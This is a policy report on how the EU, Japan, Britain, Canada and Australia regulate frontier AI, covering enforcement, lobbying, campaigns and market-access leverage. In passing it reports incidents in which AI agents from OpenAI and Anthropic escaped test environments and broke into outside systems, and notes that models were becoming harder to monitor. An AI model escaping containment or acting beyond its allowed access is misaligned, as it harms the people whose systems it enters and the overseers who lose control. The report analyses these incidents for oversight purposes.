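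Developers of these models have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks they must address, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Canada's lapsed bill had no such requirement.

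The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Once they become aware of an incident, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

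Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated the Act did not trust the Commission to write the code unsupervised. In March 2025, members from several parties and the former Spanish minister who had led the talks for the governments signed *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025). They were worried about weaker protection for rights rather than extinction, and objected that a new draft made it voluntary to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). When the final version appeared, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on AI, accepted it as a compromise and a first layer of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

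Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Signing is not a complete defence. Parliament's research service points out that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

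### Four months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. During that time it had to ask for access to models, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that talks with OpenAI were under way and that those with Anthropic were proving more difficult. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the MEP Piotr Müller that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

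*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describe the EU enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how developers must give access to a model and how they can defend themselves before they are fined.

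| Power | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers, and fine a company for false ones | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluate a model | Require access and appoint outside experts to test it | None |
| Order measures | Make a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
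| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

The clearest result so far may have come before any of these powers existed. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about break-ins by their agents before the news became public (Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Australia, which imposed no reporting duty, waited 12 weeks to hear about the Medicare breach. This comparison somewhat overstates the EU's advantage. OpenAI may have discovered the Medicare breach much later than the Hugging Face one, and Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion. Still, by July OpenAI had a legal reason to report to the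 EU and an office in Brussels to contact.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but did not name the companies.

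OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen's officials were asking developers about external evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. By November the Commission was asking the two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. That question is closer to the problem of loss of control than the questions about the break-ins, because a developer that cannot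 follow what a model is doing will struggle to correct it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The difference matters to the companies because opening proceedings, unlike asking questions, is a step towards a possible fine.

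The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares put its staff at 145 in July, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Britain's institute has far more technical experts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for active enforcement, wanted the Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible for catastrophic risk. However, most of those developers are American, and Donald Trump had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" over a fine on Google.

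### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times also placed the Hugging Face break-in in a murky area for enforcement.

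The Commission could reply that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research, a reading that Bloomberg's sources said was possible. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would make little sense if everything that happened before release were ignored. But Article 55 applies to developers of models on the European market. A company could accept that it must assess risks from the development of a model it sells and still deny that it has any duty to the Commission over an experimental model it never sold.

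The facts may therefore matter as much as the law. If a company was testing a model that Europeans could already use, the exclusion for activity "prior to" release does not obviously apply. If the model was an early version of one the company later released, it is harder, but still possible, to argue that the exclusion does not apply. The law would be hardest to apply to a model built only for internal use.

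A second argument is that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents broke into a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither developer intended its agents to leave the laboratory. A court might therefore find that the exclusion still applies, although it would be odd for a careful company that planned a field trial to have duties when a careless one that caused the same damage by accident had none.

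*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) analysed the exemptions for scientific and product-oriented research and found that they are narrower than many researchers assumed and often do not fit the way AI research is done. That helps the Commission a little, although the paper's concern was that the law might burden researchers too much.

Parliament is partly responsible for the uncertainty, because its 2023 position contained a very similar exclusion. Legislators had a good reason for it, as they did not want university laboratories to fill in forms before running an experiment. Few people at the time expected a laboratory test to damage a company over the internet. Australia's planned law would avoid the problem if it covers development as promised. In the EU, the Court of Justice would make the final decision, probably years after any fine. The Commission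 might still gain from opening a case, because even if it lost, Parliament would learn which words to change.

### What MEPs have demanded

The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. Members had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the AI Act, concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe", according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

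Much of the hearing was about dependence on the United States. In June the American government had made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and it had only recently lifted the restriction. Dirk Gotink, another Dutch member, thought this showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Van Sparrentak asked what the company was doing to keep its models out of the wrong hands. Greenberg cited a programme in which about 150 organisations used Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in their software, and found more than 10,000 in the first month. The programme was useful against attacks by people, but the hearing took place two days too early for the committee to ask about attacks by the models themselves.

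After the break-ins, the sharpest criticism of the Commission came from Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same party as its president, Ursula von der Leyen. He said that enforcement of the duty to prevent loss of control was "not on the level" he wanted, and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. He spoke less than two months after the powers took effect, which is early to judge a regulator, but his complaint about methods is fair if models change faster than the Commission can finish an investigation.

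Voss also wanted rules on liability. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI prove their claims, but later dropped it. Voss and Benifei had asked the Commission to revive it in an updated form, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*. The break-ins gave them a better example. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that van Sparrentak, Benifei, Voss and others saw gaps that left European people and businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments went wrong (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

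The EU's revised law on defective products covers software from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for products on the market. A company hacked by an experimental AI agent would have to sue under national law and prove that the developer was at fault, using evidence that the developer holds. Liability rules could fix this without anyone having to decide what the research exemption means.

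Others want the Commission to use the powers it already has. In November, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined researchers in a letter to EU leaders. The letter asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also called for the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about computing use, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. This may be the more urgent request, since the safety team has only 38 people. Scientific advisers have also asked for closer oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe. In October, Virkkunen maintained that the existing Act is enough.

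Parliament has pushed for stricter rules, but in March 2026 it also backed postponing other parts of the Act (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*), and most duties on high-risk uses such as hiring will now start in December 2027. The delay did not change the rules for frontier models. This suggests that members who want less paperwork for ordinary businesses do not necessarily object to duties on a few very large developers, a distinction that Canadian and Korean debates have often blurred.

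The Commission has also started to seek advice on the more distant danger. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the 60-member scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). The panel can also issue alerts, which can lead the Commission to investigate.

### Japan's law without penalties

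The Diet passed Japan's AI promotion act on 28 May 2025. The act created a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan. Under Article 7, businesses are to cooperate with the government's policies, but there is no penalty for refusing. Article 16 has the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and it can then give companies guidance, advice and information. The act has no compute threshold and no category for frontier models.

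Japan's legislators mainly worried about falling behind. In a government survey from the year before the bill, about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Officials acknowledged that many Japanese felt uneasy about AI. They argued that criminal, privacy and copyright law already dealt with particular harms, so the new act should promote the technology and coordinate the ministries. Australia's government took a similar view of existing law until July 2026.

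That view is most convincing when a person uses AI to commit a familiar crime, and less so when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it. Guidance might still persuade a developer to improve its containment, and Japanese companies often follow official guidance that they could legally ignore. But the frontier developers are American and Chinese, and have less reason to worry about their standing with a Japanese ministry.

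Committees in both houses attached resolutions to the bill. The Diet often uses such resolutions to tell ministers how to apply a law, but they do not bind the government. The lower house committee's resolution asked, among other things, for stronger action against sexual deepfakes, which were already harming people in Japan.

Deepfakes were also an early test of Japan's voluntary approach. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, to make sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, which hosts the chatbot, to improve its safeguards. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the company did not. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators in several other countries were pressing it at the same time, and some could impose fines, so it is hard to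 tell what Japan's request would have achieved alone. Onoda's mention of legal measures also suggests she thought a request might not be enough.

Cooperation has brought Japan some access to frontier AI and some expertise in it. The government set up a safety institute in February 2024, and Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with it in October 2025, when the company was opening a Tokyo office. That December the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for the institute's staff to double. A larger institute would make better use of any access it gets, but that access would still depend on companies' consent, as Britain's much bigger institute found when Anthropic withheld a model.

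If an experimental agent from California got into a Japanese hospital's network, Japanese officials could ask its developer what had happened, but Japan's act would not let them penalize the developer for refusing to answer. The European Commission could demand an answer and fine the company for a false one, although the company would probably first argue that the test was outside the Commission's authority.

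## How campaigners and companies have reached legislators

British and Canadian legislators began to discuss superintelligence seriously in the winter of 2025–26. ControlAI, the group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill, had been briefing members of both parliaments. AI companies were also talking to politicians, but mostly to ministers.

### From a cold email to a bill

In the autumn of 2024, ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians it had never met. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to members themselves, not just their staff.

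After each briefing, ControlAI asked the member to sign a public statement. MPs and staffers who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and about half the members it briefed signed. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI.

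Campaigners then helped legislators with speeches. Parallel Parliament records that in January 2026 Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech". Others seem to have borrowed its language. Three weeks later, Baroness Foster warned peers about systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability", wording very close to ControlAI's own definition of superintelligence. Her words are among the extracts from the debate that lovkush collected in *A pause on superintelligent AI*. In the same debate Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, said that he had written his speech himself and consulted no other "agency, alive or automatic", which may have been a joke about chatbots, lobbyists or both.

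ControlAI also gave Downing Street a full draft bill and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to champion one. Sobel, who had signed the statement, took up the "kill switch" amendment in March and the superintelligence bill in September. The letter to Andy Burnham came three days after the bill.

Campaigners asked members for a little more at each step. García Martínez says openly that conversations moved on to prohibition as members came to understand the issue. This is an ordinary way to persuade people, but it means the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many members support a ban.

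### Two statements and what they commit people to

The figures below are ControlAI's own, and the wording comes from ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK and its Canadian counterpart.

| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| First briefings | Autumn 2024 | July 2025 |
| Staff briefing lawmakers | About three | One |
| Public supporters | More than 125 by August 2026, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | More than 40 by November 2026 |
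| What supporters call for | "Binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" | An international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence |
| What this means at home | A law that Labour had already promised | No specific domestic law |

The UK statement does not mention a ban. Its sentence about extinction reports what scientists and company heads have said, so a member could sign without thinking extinction likely. Labour MPs who signed were also only asking their government to keep a manifesto promise. But in January Lord Clement-Jones told peers that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, then listed its proposals, which included banning deliberate work on superintelligence. Listeners could have concluded that all of those parliamentarians wanted a ban.

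The Canadian statement calls for much more. Its phrase "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan used in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, implies a treaty under which countries can check each other's compliance. The statement also claims that experts have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This goes further than the 2023 statement on extinction, which gave the two risks similar priority without calling them equally large.

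The Canadian request is politically easier for its supporters at home because it doesn't require them to regulate Cohere or any other Canadian company, and diplomats would do the hard work. ControlAI's German *Campaign Statement* reused the request's text and at one point still named Canada as the negotiator.

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio, runs the Canadian campaign alone. ControlAI says he briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026, more than any other non-profit did in the country that month. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), written under the name Ishual, he says he had briefed more than 135 lawmakers by late November, nearly a third of Parliament.

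ControlAI published the statement in June with more than 30 supporters. An early list has 12 individual names, including two former Liberal environment ministers, plus one MP who signed for all Bloc Québécois MPs. Most of the first supporters were therefore added by a single party's decision. The statement came out only days before the government released its AI strategy, too late to influence it much.

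### Other groups, other requests

In Australia, Greg Sadler's charity Good Ancestors asked for a national AI safety institute, a request that was much easier to grant. Its campaign, Australians for AI Safety, organised a joint submission from more than 40 experts to the 2024 Senate inquiry calling for the institute. According to the campaign's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, Sadler argued that the government would not achieve its economic aims for AI unless it could reassure the public about safety. The campaign also cited a University of Queensland finding that 80% of Australians considered AI risk a global priority. Senator David Pocock said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes.

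Microsoft's witness told the same inquiry that Australia would benefit from an institute, so at least one large company supported the request.

The Future of Life Institute relies more on famous names. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Foster cited the call in the Lords three months later. Such lists give politicians cover because an idea backed by a Nobel laureate and a prince is harder to dismiss as eccentric, although the prince's signature is not evidence about AI.

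Researchers and former employees of AI developers who testify, such as Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, bring expertise that a campaign group can't supply itself. Some also work with the campaigns. Kokotajlo and David Krueger, who testified in Ottawa, have endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement.

### Companies go to ministers

The fullest count of company lobbying comes from two of the companies' opponents, members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They went through British ministers' published meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 about AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial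 meeting across all departments.

The authors disclose their connection to ControlAI and acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Other counts show a similar pattern. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) covers ministers in London and Edinburgh and members of the Scottish Parliament. Its baseline of 42 contacts in 2022 is very low because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Barber's *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’* (2026) reports that 84% of ministerial meetings on data centres were with businesses or trade associations.

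Britain also has a lobbying register, but it covers only consultants who lobby for clients. Twelve AI organisations appear in it, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three lobbying firms. The register leaves out companies' own policy teams, and MPs do not have to publish their meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies brief the backbenchers ControlAI is trying to reach.

Official records give only a rough idea of what companies and ministers discuss. In the week before the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others about the plan's objectives, according to his department (DSIT, 2025). Redacted documents that Tech.eu obtained for *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) show that he also discussed energy and future AI summits with Anthropic, and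 explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*, Kyle defended such meetings as "how you unlock innovation."

He has a point, since a minister who never met developers would regulate them badly. The imbalance is a bigger problem than the meetings themselves, because a minister who hears from nine companies for every critic will know in detail what a rule would cost but much less about what might happen without it.

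Investment promises make companies' views harder to ignore. Technology firms pledged £14 billion alongside the action plan, according to *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025), an article by the campaign group The Citizens. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British firm Nscale. These accounts do not show any company making its money conditional on lighter rules. Companies would seldom need to set such a condition, because a minister who has just announced an investment already has a reason not to upset the investor.

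Companies have asked committees for different things, as Google and Anthropic did in Australia. One witness before Canada's House industry committee on 1 June argued that strict rules would not make AI safer in Canada but would mean "less Canadian participation in AI" (House of Commons of Canada (2026)). The witness suggested borrowing from American state laws, since companies had to comply with those anyway. That would make Canadian rules cheap to follow, but Canada could then never require more than an American state already had.

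### Matt Clifford and the route from government to Anthropic

Clifford helped build much of Britain's AI policy. He wrote the action plan, worked on the 2023 Bletchley summit and set up the taskforce that became AISI. At the start of September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. At the time he was still chairing ARIA, which buys AI services from Anthropic.

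The business department had approved Clifford's holding both the ARIA chair and his Anthropic job. He was to step back from any ARIA business that might involve a conflict of interest, and ARIA said its executives handled the Anthropic contract without him. Dame Chi Onwurah still objected in her letter of 4 September, and Clifford announced his resignation three days later. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

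There is no evidence that Clifford did anything improper. But stepping back from particular decisions could deal with only part of the problem, because as chair he would still learn which technologies the state was funding and what its officials thought of them. That knowledge is useful to someone whose job is to deal with governments. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the department's assessment. At the government's request, Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, so he would hold both jobs for two months.

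The case is also a rare example of a parliamentary committee getting a quick result on AI. Onwurah did not need a new law, because the job was a public post and the case embarrassed the government.

Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, now advises Anthropic. His former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, represented the company before Liam Byrne's committee in October. Official advisers noted that Sunak had been out of office for 14 months and would not advise on UK policy, but admitted it was hard to show that everything he knew was out of date (UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI. Campaign groups can offer politicians briefings and publicity but cannot offer comparable jobs.

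### How much difference the campaigns made

ControlAI recruits supporters quickly. The Torchbearer paper compares it with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, while ControlAI reached 125 in 16 months on a much less familiar subject. However, 32 of the 125 sat in the devolved legislatures, which cannot pass Sobel's bill. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI.

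Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI took about 13 months to pass 100 supporters, or about eight a month, then added about five a month until May. In August its website still gave the total as more than 125. The group may have turned its attention to the bill. Speeches and questions were becoming more common, though, and García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

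Signing on to ControlAI's campaign does not commit a legislator to vote a particular way, and its supporters do not all want the same thing. Baroness Berger, who fronts the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would mean serious investment in British AI, official recognition of the threat, and guardrails, but she did not mention a ban. Ministers announced a climate bill 18 months after Friends of the Earth began its climate campaign, whereas after two years ControlAI has a private member's bill that the government opposes.

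ControlAI's influence is hard to separate from that of other events. Fairfax was already speaking about AI risk in July 2023, more than a year before the briefings started, and thanked a young Cambridge researcher for help (Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023)). His January question quoted the head of MI5. García Martínez herself credits sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI with making members more receptive. The break-in followed in July, and in September the heads of the AI companies themselves called for action, setting off a worldwide argument, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*.

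Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the organization's work led to the Canadian hearings. The timing fits, since Buteau began his meetings two months before the ethics committee agreed to its study. Luc Thériault, who proposed the study, had cited the 2023 statement on extinction. Both accounts could be true, because ControlAI's briefings rely heavily on that statement.

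ControlAI's campaign has probably changed what backbenchers discuss much more than what governments do, though comparing countries gives only limited evidence of this. The group briefs lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. Members in Britain and Canada have talked about superintelligence far more than those in Australia or South Korea, and in very similar words. But South Korea has passed a law with duties covering the largest models and Australia has promised a regulator, while Britain and Canada have done neither.

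It is also unclear how much the companies influenced legislation. Labour met them hundreds of times and did not introduce the law it had promised on the most powerful AI models. Lobbying may be the reason, but ministers also wanted economic growth and good relations with Donald Trump, so they might have delayed the law anyway. The companies were, however, talking to the people who decide which bills get parliamentary time, while ControlAI mostly was not.

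### Present harms and the narrow circle

One objection to these campaigns is that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Committees have limited time, and the Canadian ethics committee spent most of its first AI hearings on superintelligence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié replied to that committee that Canada could prepare for advanced AI "in a manner that also addresses current risks". Some measures would do both. For example, a regulator that can demand a company's records could investigate either a dangerous chatbot or an escaped agent. But a treaty banning superintelligence would do nothing for someone denied housing by an algorithm.

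So far, concern about catastrophic risk has not displaced legislation on present harms. Britain banned AI tools for making sexual images without consent, and Canada's government introduced a bill on chatbots and children, but neither country has passed a law on frontier models. If anything, deepfakes have drawn members of parliament towards the subject of catastrophic risk, as García Martínez noticed.

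A stronger objection is that legislators rely on a narrow circle of people. Connor Leahy, who had spoken to Canadian MPs as head of Conjecture, appeared before senators in April as ControlAI's US director (Senate of Canada, 2026). Gabriel Alfour, his colleague at Conjecture, has also testified, as have Miotti and Buteau. A member who heard all four, then read a ControlAI briefing and a speech that ControlAI had helped write, might mistake them for several independent sources that agreed.

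Campaigners can reply that others share their concern. Bengio, Hinton and AISI's directors have all expressed serious concern about losing control of AI, and none of them works for ControlAI. Alfour also told the committee that he had helped found ControlAI. But many experts disagree about the danger, and other Canadians struggled to be heard. More than 160 academics and civil society groups objected to the government's 30-day consultation on AI, and some critics organised their own public consultation. Committees could ask every witness, whether from a campaign or a company, to declare who funds them and whether they helped to draft any member's speech, question or bill.

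## Powers states hold at home: market access, data centres and safety testing

The British, Canadian, Australian and South Korean governments control who may sell AI and who may build data centres in their countries, and they can pay experts to test models. Governments have used all three powers, but rarely with catastrophic risk in mind. None of these powers lets them order a laboratory in California to stop a training run.

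### What a market is worth

The argument from market access is that a developer will obey a country's rules if selling there is worth more than the cost of obeying them. But a developer can stay in the market and break the rules, so the likely penalty matters too. Suppose a company makes a profit of $200 million a year in a country and would have to spend $30 million a year to meet its safety rules. The company would make more money by staying than by leaving, but whether it obeys depends on whether it expects breaking the rules to cost more than $30 million a year.

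South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,300, fails that test even if the company is certain to pay it. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, about 74,000 times the Korean maximum. Spending $30 million to avoid a fine of that size makes sense if the company thinks the chance of paying it is above 2%.

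The comparison slightly overstates the EU's leverage, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine on a first offender and appeals can take years. It also understates South Korea's, because the country's ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. If the company in the example saw a 15% chance that a suspension would cost it a year's Korean profit, spending the $30 million would again be worthwhile. A credible power to stop sales is more useful to a small country than a huge fine, since a company might leave if the fine exceeded the value of the market.

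A government can also make its rules cheaper to obey by asking for what other countries already require. Most of the cost of incident reporting comes from monitoring AI agents and investigating what they did, which a company only has to do once. Donald Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A company that already reports to Washington and Brussels could send much the same document to Canberra at very little extra cost. A government needs a much bigger market to get companies to follow a rule that no other country has, such as one requiring a separate version of the model.

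Australia is the latest country to try setting conditions on access to its market. In July, *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) interpreted Anthony Albanese's speech as a signal that it would do so. The regulator he promised in November will be able to impose large fines, but it would have more influence if it could also stop a company from selling in Australia.

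### Would companies withhold their products?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that companies will keep their best products out of the country. Companies have done this several times, mostly because of privacy and competition law.

| Product | Rule at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | An order from the privacy regulator | OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and returned after about four weeks |
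| Google's Bard chatbot in the EU, 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | It arrived nearly four months after its British launch |
| Apple's AI features on iPhones in the EU, 2024–25 | Competition rules for large platforms | They arrived about five months after their American launch |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, in the EU from 2024 | Uncertainty about privacy law | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU |

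In the first three cases, people got the product after waiting weeks or months. Such delays annoy users and cost some businesses money, but a short delay to a frontier model could make a country safer if people elsewhere discovered its faults first. Llama is the exception, and it fits the market argument well because Meta gave the models away and so lost little revenue by leaving Europe out.

A company may also refuse a small country's terms to discourage larger countries from copying them. This may be why Meta blocked news in Canada, where the law would have cost it little for a company of its size.

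None of these disputes was about catastrophic risk. The closest test is the EU's AI Act, whose safety duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling to Europeans, which is good evidence that companies will put up with duties to assess and report risks, at least in a market of 450 million people. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react to a law like the one Max Tegmark proposed to Canadian MPs, which would require proof of safety that nobody can yet provide.

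A country that regulates lightly to keep its access to American models can lose it anyway. Rasser (2026) noted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. No middle power's safety law has had a comparable effect.

### What selling rules miss

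Market-access rules apply when a company offers a product to customers. South Korean or Australian rules of this kind would not cover a developer in California using its strongest model only for its own research, although such use is the most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

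A government can partly solve this by attaching its conditions to the company instead of the product. American drug regulators do something similar when they inspect factories abroad. A manufacturer that turns inspectors away can lose the right to sell that factory's drugs in the United States. Australia could bar a developer from selling any model there unless its safety practices covered all its models, including unreleased ones. Albanese's plan seems to move towards this approach, since it covers development as well as sale.

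But Australia, with 28 million people, has less leverage than the United States, which has the world's most valuable drug market. The threat of losing market access would also weaken as companies' internal models became more useful. If a model could speed up research enough to put its developer ahead of every rival, the company might give up its Australian sales to keep inspectors out, and the threat would then fail for the systems that worry researchers most.

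A government has some influence over an open-weight model before its release if the developer does business in the country. Afterwards there may be no seller to fine, and rules on use deter only people who obey the law. Meta's licence had this weakness, since it deterred European companies with lawyers but could not stop a European who had the files from running them.

### Land, power and planning approval

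Frontier developers need large sites with a lot of electricity, and governments help decide who gets them. A government could approve a data centre on condition that its users gave the state's testers early access to new models, or that the operator kept records of large training runs. A company that broke the conditions would risk losing a site it had already paid for.

Australia has gone furthest in using its control over data centres, but for purposes other than AI safety. In *AI in Australia's interests*, published on 15 July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to make large data centres underwrite their new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections and cut their electricity use when the grid needs it. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) adds that operators would have to be net generators of energy, and that the government offered faster approvals as part of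 the package. The July announcement lists safety among the requirements that the new system would help to check, but its specific rules for data centres are about power, water and location.

This is understandable, because voters get an electricity bill every few months and have never experienced an AI catastrophe. But every condition makes it more expensive to build data centres in Australia. If the government later wants early access to models, it will be adding to the demands on companies that have already agreed to pay for power stations.

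Developers also make demands of governments. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government in April and has reportedly warned that its investment depends on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations, according to Computer Weekly. It can bargain because a training run works just as well in Texas or Norway. Developers have less choice about where to run a finished model, because some customers need fast replies, and banks and government departments often want their data kept in the country. Governments therefore have less bargaining power over training, when dangerous abilities first appear, than over data centres that serve local customers.

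In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an effect that can give governments this kind of leverage, though Senator David Pocock doubted that the leverage was real. A mining company could choose between countries before it dug a mine, but it could not move the mine afterwards, so the host government could then demand better terms. Data centres are only partly like mines, because the building and grid connection cannot be moved but the chips can. The chips account for most of the cost and go out of date within several years, and each replacement gives both sides a chance to renegotiate. A government that wants safety conditions should write them into the original approval and apply them to every later generation of chips.

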